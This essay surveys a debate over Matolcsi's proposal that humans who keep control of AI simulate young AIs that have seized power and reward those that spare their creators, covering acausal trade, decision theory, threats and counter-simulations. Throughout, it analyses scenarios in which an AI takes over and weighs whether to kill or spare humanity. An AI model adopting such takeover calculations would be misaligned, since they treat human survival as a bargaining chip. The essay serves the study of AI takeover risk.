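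But refusing to update helps an AI only if testers can't fake the evidence and can work out what the AI *would* do on seeing it, perhaps by inspecting its computations. If they can fake the evidence perfectly, the AI is just as likely to see it in a test as in base reality, so it shouldn't change the AI's credence and no commitment is necessary. Bostrom thinks advanced simulators could fake the result of any experiment we could now perform. If the testers can't fake the evidence, an AI that updates normally will still behave well throughout the test, because it won't see convincing evidence until afterwards. But if they can work out how it would respond to such evidence, the AI is like someone looking at a full transparent box, and it will follow through only if it is updateless or has bound itself.

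Refusing to revise its credence that it is simulated is also a clumsy way for an agent to keep such a commitment. An updateless agent can accept that it is almost certainly real and still spare its creators, because sparing them is the best policy according to its prior. An agent that refuses to revise its credence will misjudge every other question that depends on whether it is simulated, such as whether its plans will have lasting effects.

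The refusal in the post is also one-sided, because the AI only refuses to revise its credence downwards. Suppose its credence is 50%, and a test will move it to 80% or 20% with equal probability. If the AI accepts the higher result but ignores the lower one, its expected credence after the test is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. It knows before looking that its credence will rise on average, whether or not it is simulated, so it has no reason to trust its later credence.

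Readers of the post objected that the simulators might be testing the AI for anything, such as how efficiently it uses the Sun, how well it performs as an opponent in a game, or whether it is willing to get rid of its creators. If the AI assigns a one-in-a-million chance to being tested for mercy, and the same chance to a test that offers the same reward for the opposite behaviour, the two cancel out and give it no reason to spare anyone. The post's author replied that simulators who bother to include an AI's creators probably care what happens to them, and that simulations are less useful the further they depart from reality. One reader answered that humans might make most of their detailed simulations for entertainment.

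The author's reply gives the AI some reason to think a test of mercy is more likely than its opposite, and even a small difference in probability could outweigh such a small loss of sunlight. If the reward equals the AI's whole income, a test of mercy has to be more likely by only 4.5 in ten billion. But this comparison depends on what simulators want, which the AI has to estimate before it commits. If that estimate is wrong, refusing to revise its credence won't correct the mistake.

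## Whether promises to reward simulated AIs can bind anyone

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation still needs a reason to think the simulators will reward it for sparing its creators. Matolcsi proposed in 2024 that people promise such a reward now. If humanity succeeds in building AI that shares its goals and settles much of the universe, humanity would simulate young AIs that have just seized power and give ten real planets to each one that leaves its humans alone. An AI that seizes power in base reality couldn't tell whether it was one of the simulated AIs, so it might leave the real Earth alone too.

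### From deterrence to payment

Matolcsi traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to an online discussion group in 2007. Nelson wanted to deter rogue AIs by having a friendly AI simulate them and switch off any that destroyed humanity, before they could achieve their goals.

*Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post, compares the same idea to a story by the philosopher Adam Elga. In the story, Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, in identical surroundings, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes, with some discomfort, that Dr. Evil should surrender because he can't tell whether he is the duplicate. The post also lists six ways the deterrent could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considers simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to believe that its world is real.

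In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "anthropic capture" for how an AI could be influenced by simulators who may not exist. *Message to Any Future AI* addresses such an AI directly. It argues that the AI is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence towards humans, and that this simulation may be inside others.

Matolcsi replaces the punishment with a payment. His proposal has four steps:

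1. Humans who have kept control of their AI simulate societies that are about to build one, in enough detail to fool an AI just clever enough to take over.
2. When an AI takes over in a simulation, the humans watch what it does. It may stop others from building dangerous AI, but it must not otherwise harm its humans.
3. The AI must also rewrite itself so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it tests whether it is in a simulation, and before it becomes clever enough to find out.
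4. If the AI complies, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and it gets at most a computer to run on.

The reward falls in proportion to the number of people the AI kills while taking over. Matolcsi would still give two planets to an AI that left only part of the population alive and free.

### What the deal is worth to the AI

Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't count simulated ones. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. If it assigns probability s to being in one, its expected gain from sparing humanity is 10s − (1 − s) = 11s − 1 planets.

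| Credence in being in such a simulation | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net value of sparing humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 | −0.89 planets |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.45 planets |
| 1/11 (about 9%) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.75 | +1.75 planets |
| 2/3 | 6.67 | 0.33 | +6.33 planets |
| 90% | 9.00 | 0.10 | +8.90 planets |

The 2/3 figure comes from Matolcsi's example, in which evolved life keeps control half the time and, when it does, always runs two simulations. The AI doesn't need to be sure that winning civilisations will do this. If only one in 20 did, there would be one simulated AI for every ten real ones, and the AI would break even.

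One planet may be too small a reward, because an AI that spares humans might not be able to turn the whole Earth into a factory for space probes, and so would start expanding later. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If aliens are expanding towards Earth, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as much as one hundred-millionth. He would then raise the reward to a ten-millionth of the universe, so that the AI still gains ten times as much if it is simulated as it loses if it is real.

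This would still take only a small share of the winners' resources. If they divided the universe equally among the eight billion people now alive, 80 people would together own a hundred-millionth of it.

### Paying after the danger has passed

The deal requires the AI to commit before it learns whether it is real, and the humans to commit to giving the promised reward when they are already safe.

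By the time the humans hand over the reward, they have nothing to gain from it in their own world, because their AI didn't turn on them and the reward can't change that. The people who benefit live in worlds where the AI won. The humans giving the reward are in much the same position as an agent that Omega asks for $100 after the coin has landed tails, except that the other worlds might exist. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, humanity may win in some branches of history and lose in others. The deal is then an acausal trade in which humans in one branch give up planets, an AI in another gives up the use of the Earth, and neither can check what the other does.

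Matolcsi wanted to commit because he expected his feelings to change. He now fears that AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a few planets to prevent it seems worthwhile to him. A million years after humanity has won, he may have become a total utilitarian, someone who wants to maximize total happiness. He would then see little sense in giving up ten planets to save one. He described the commitment as his present self yelling at his future self to help anyway.

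A commenter called Buck advised against this. He thought acausal trade might be dangerous, so people should commit only to considering the argument carefully once they are safe, and to going ahead if it still seems good. Matolcsi agreed about the danger but worried that his future self, no longer at risk, would use that reflection to talk himself out of paying.

Wei Dai compared the commitment to a child's vow to spend a future fortune on comic books, and saw no moral, physical or motivational force in one agent yelling at another to do something it doesn't want to do. Matolcsi answered that an adult who became rich probably would keep a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the money on comic books, which is $100 for someone with $10 billion.

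Dai doubted that this carries over to the far future. Rich people hardly notice a small loss partly because they run out of good ways to spend money. But a utilitarian who can turn any amount of matter into happy lives doesn't run out, so a hundred-millionth of the universe, which might be hundreds of trillions of stars, matters to them as much as it would if they owned nothing else. Dai accepted that people might keep the promise in case they owed something to their former selves, but he didn't expect future people to think this way.

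Dai seems right that a vow can't bind someone who no longer sees any reason to keep it. Humans who had a superintelligent AI could perhaps bind their successors by building the promised reward into the AI's goals, but this is the kind of strong commitment Buck warned against. It would also be hard to undo if the trade turned out to be a mistake.

Matolcsi settled on a weaker promise. If humanity wins, he is still alive, and no unknown objection has come up, he will argue for the scheme and put a significant fraction of his own resources into it. He invited others to say the same, so that future AIs could read it. The promise doesn't bind him, but the AI only has to predict what the winners will do. In the example above, sparing humanity is worthwhile if the AI thinks at least one winning civilisation in 20 will give the reward. One commenter suggested that an AI that had no idea whether humans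 would keep their word might put the chance at 50%, which would make sparing humanity worth 4.5 planets.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who largely agreed with the post, thought a promise would help only under narrow conditions. Someone who will care about other branches as much as their own can pay later without promising first. Someone who follows UDT will pay anyway, and someone who follows CDT has no reason to promise, because a promise made here doesn't cause anyone elsewhere to do the same. That leaves people who follow EDT and care mainly about their own world. They would promise because doing so is evidence that others have promised to rescue them.

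Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, also thinks the right kind of agent doesn't need a promise. He says he would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker because, at the cash machine, he imagines that not paying means dying in the desert. He expects some civilisations to pay for others' rescue for similar reasons. So the promise is unnecessary if the winners are updateless. If they are updateful, whether they pay depends on what they care about by then.

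### Binding the AI before it knows where it is

The proposal includes Step 3 because the AI will learn more as it grows. Once it has spread across many galaxies, it will doubt that anyone would simulate so much, and its credence that it is in a simulation will fall. A CDT agent still free to choose would then take the Earth.

A young CDT agent can accept the deal while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation. If it binds itself, it expects to gain 11s − 1 planets. If it investigates first, it gains nothing, because the simulators will stop it if it is in a simulation, and otherwise it keeps the planet it already had. It should therefore bind itself whenever s is above 1/11. A CDT agent that already knows it is real when it first hears of the deal has no reason to accept.

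However, the AI may not be able to bind itself. To do so, it must write a rule into its own code that will still hold after it builds far cleverer successors. Matolcsi points out that this requires the AI to solve its own version of the problem its makers failed to solve. He would allow it as much time as it needs, and thinks it would want to solve the problem anyway before building successors. Until it does, it can't bind its successors, much as humans can't bind their descendants.

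An updateless agent doesn't have to bind itself. It compares how many planets it would gain from a policy of sparing humans in worlds that humans control with how many it would lose in worlds that it controls. It chooses the better policy and keeps to it after learning which kind of world it is in. The number of simulations doesn't affect this comparison. Suppose humans and AIs win equally often, and each winning civilisation has 20 planets to give away.

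| How the humans pay | CDT agent's credence in being simulated | Value of sparing humanity to a CDT agent | Value to an updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulations, ten planets each | 2/3 | +6.33 | 20 − 1 = +19 |
| 20 simulations, one planet each | 20/21 | +0.90 | 20 − 1 = +19 |
| 20 planets for a good prediction, with no simulation | 0 | −1 | 20 − 1 = +19 |

The last column adds up the results in one world of each kind. The CDT agent accepts in the first two rows and refuses in the third, because an agent that couldn't be the prediction has nothing to gain by influencing it. Running more simulations makes the CDT agent more confident that it is in one, but it also shrinks the reward for each simulation if the humans' budget is fixed.

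Soares uses a more extreme case to argue that simulations don't reduce what humanity must offer the AI. Suppose humanity survives in one branch in a billion and simulates the AI a trillion times there. Simulated copies then outnumber real ones by 1,000 to 1. But for every planet the humans ask for, the AI gives up a billion planets across the other branches. The surviving branch must offer the AI more than a billion planets in total for each one requested, however many simulations it runs.

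Matolcsi accepts that the number of simulations doesn't matter to an AI that maximises expected utility. He would still run many, because the first AI to take over may not reason that way, and a high chance of being in a simulation might sway it when a small chance of a huge reward wouldn't. He also takes seriously the possibility that an AI would dismiss hypothetical simulators and keep the planet it has.

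People might react to such an offer the same way an AI would. One commenter pointed out that if crows had come to rule the Earth in some other history, their descendants might now reward humans for treating crows well, so anyone who thinks an AI should respond to Matolcsi's offer should consider being kinder to crows. Matolcsi replied that no crow ever feared losing to the primates and wished for such a deal, whereas many of the humans who survive will remember fearing AI. This makes humans more likely than crows to give the promised reward, but it doesn't make an AI more likely to act on the offer.

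Greenblatt raises a further problem for acausal trade without simulations. An AI makes most of the sacrifice of sparing humans while it is taking over and soon afterwards, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant humans will do. If its decision doesn't depend on whether they would reward it, they have no reason to. He thinks a clear and binding promise by the humans might solve this, which gives the promise some value even when both sides are updateless.

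### Whether the winners could afford it

Soares doubts that the winning civilisations have enough resources to make the trade. He argues that a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that humanity succeeds in 20% of branches, because a person can be unsure whether a problem is too hard for humanity even if nearly every branch has the same answer. If humanity is 75 lucky quantum events away from success, each with even odds, it succeeds in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². A winning civilisation could own roughly that many stars, so by giving away its entire universe it could buy one star for each branch that failed.

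The deal would fail well before that point. Suppose there are a billion losing branches for every winning one, and the AI in each losing branch gives up a hundred-millionth of its universe to spare humanity. Compensating those AIs would take a billion times that amount from the winning branch, or ten universes.

Matolcsi replied that humans in branches that separated from ours 200 years ago could also reward the AI, and that far more chance events have had time to make a difference since then. Soares agreed that 75 chance events could change a great deal over 50 years, since they affect which people are born. But he argued that the people who care most about us are in branches that separated recently, and few of them survive if we don't. Survivors are more common in branches that separated long ago, but they also have many more doomed populations to rescue.

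Greenblatt and Matolcsi also argued that Soares's own career shows he can't think success is so rare. Whether any given person is born depends on small quantum events. If one researcher's birth makes success even one ten-billionth more likely, then success can't be as rare as one branch in 2⁷⁵, measured from before that birth. If no researcher makes that much difference, Matolcsi thinks researchers should buy mosquito nets instead of doing research. Soares answered that his work matters in the worlds where success is still within reach, and that he doesn't know whether this is one of them. He also said he had never meant 2⁷⁵ as an estimate of humanity's chances today. Success may still be rare, as he argued, but he has no number to support this.

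The reward could also come from other species. Greenblatt suggests assuming, conservatively, that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and spends a millionth of its share on saving others from their AIs. That comes to one hundred-millionth of all resources, which he thinks is plenty to keep humans alive. It only just covers Matolcsi's higher estimate for a year's delay, but is 50 times the lower one. Greenblatt warns that far more would be needed if several AIs were racing each other, since even a short delay could then cause an AI large losses.

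Greenblatt describes the arrangement as insurance. Suppose three species on different planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing to their AI. If every winner gives up resources to rescue the losers, all three species survive unless all three lose, so each species' chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%.

Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a tumour who wants to join an insurance pool. The healthier members will want to leave once they look into who is likely to lose. Greenblatt replies that the deal is a counterfactual mugging with a digit of π. He argues that every species would want the deal before working out how competent it was, so an updateless one should honour it afterwards. Soares likens the deal to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print. He thinks an agent can reasonably ignore a distant digit of π when choosing a policy, but can't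 so easily ignore its own competence, which affects all its reasoning.

Soares also suspects that the species' chances aren't independent. If controlling AI is too hard for all of them, they will all lose and nobody will be left to pay. With three species that always win or lose together, each survives 50% of the time, just as it would without insurance. This seems a more serious problem than the fine print, because it would remain even if every species were willing to pay.

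### Why the offer is not a threat

An updateless agent has reason to refuse threats but not profitable trades. Whether the AI should do what the humans ask therefore depends partly on whether they are threatening it or offering it a profitable trade.

A threat leaves the other party worse off for refusing than if nobody had approached it. Nelson's deterrent looks like a threat, because the simulators switch off an AI that disobeys. A reader suggested that, before looking at the world, a rogue AI could protect itself by becoming unable to understand threats. But this helps only if the simulators then leave it alone. Suppose the AI would finish its work with probability 99% if it used the Earth and 98% if it spared the Earth. If the simulators punish it whether or not it understands them, ignoring them is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance that it is in a simulation is less than about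 1%.

Matolcsi designed his offer to avoid this. A simulated AI that refuses still gets a computer to run on, and he insists that it should end up glad to have existed. A real AI that refuses keeps everything it would have had without the offer. The scheme can therefore only benefit an AI that wants paperclips.

Soares points out that some kinds of AI should treat the offer of a reward as a threat. Suppose an AI wants its copies to have pleasant experiences on average. If humans create a great many copies of it and treat the disobedient ones less well than it would have treated itself, they lower that average, so the AI would rather they had never made the offer. Matolcsi replied that he was trying to deal with AIs that want paperclips, not ones like this.

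Matolcsi also made a bolder proposal for an AI that wants only to survive. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals, give it a 50% chance if it only spared the humans, and at most a 25% chance if it did neither. This offer is closer to a threat. An AI that cares how many of its copies survive gains from any chance above zero, since the simulated copies wouldn't otherwise exist. But an AI that cares what fraction survive could lose. Greenblatt objected that other simulators would make demands of such an AI too, so humans couldn't expect to get nearly everything it owned. Matolcsi accepted that the bolder proposal probably wouldn't work.

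### Rival offers

Another obstacle is Lucius Bushnaq's counter-simulations, which AIs would run after taking over. *Adam Elga on deterrence* had already listed the possibility that an AI following EDT would simulate many copies of itself.

Counter-simulations lower a young AI's credence that humans are simulating it, but they needn't change its decision if it wants real paperclips. In a counter-simulation, the AI gains no real planets by taking the Earth and loses none by sparing it, so those simulations don't affect its choice. If humans have a 0.1% chance of winning and would run a million simulations, the human-run ones still outnumber real AIs by about 1,000 to 1, however many counter-simulations the AIs run. To change the result, the AI that runs the counter-simulations would have to reward disobedience. Matolcsi similarly says that such an AI would need more resources to outbid the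 humans than to run the simulations.

Bushnaq doubted that either side would need simulations and expected the outcome to resemble ordinary bargaining. If Bob had a small probability p of winning a fight with Alice over a pie, they might agree to give him a share of roughly p instead of fighting. Humanity's share might then be enough for a billion years of survival or only for an hour. Greenblatt replied that humans need only about a hundred-millionth of the resources, so even a very small p would be enough.

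Other bidders might want the AI to do something else. Soares imagines an AI in another doomed branch that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this AI turns a planet into staples. Matolcsi thinks humans would usually win the bidding for the Earth, because they would give up many planets to save it. An AI that values every planet equally wouldn't give up more than one planet for another.

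Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises the possibility that AI systems that seek reward, or something like it, might help with a takeover because they expect future AIs to reward them afterwards. The report calls this speculative. Such an offer would compete with the humans' promise, but it has the same weakness, because an AI that has already taken over no longer needs the help it promised to reward.

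Soares also objected that the winners wouldn't know which AI to reward, because there are far too many possible goals to simulate them all. Matolcsi answered with an example of two AIs, one real and one simulated. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews, and neither knows whether it is the real one. If each is told that it will get ten planets for sparing one, provided it is the simulated AI, both have reason to spare the planet. The winners therefore don't have to guess what the real AI wants, as long as it can't tell that it isn't the simulated one.

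Soares conceded that his objection was wrong while the two men were still drafting the terms of a bet on this dispute. He still thought there was a simpler way to get the same result. A friendly civilisation that met the AI in space could buy its creators from it for a star, and an AI that foresaw this would keep copies of them to sell. Nobody would have to hide, and neither side would have to trust a promise, because they could trade on the spot. But the buyers might want humans for their own purposes, which the humans might not like. Matolcsi would run some simulations anyway, so that an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach would still have a reason to spare its creators.
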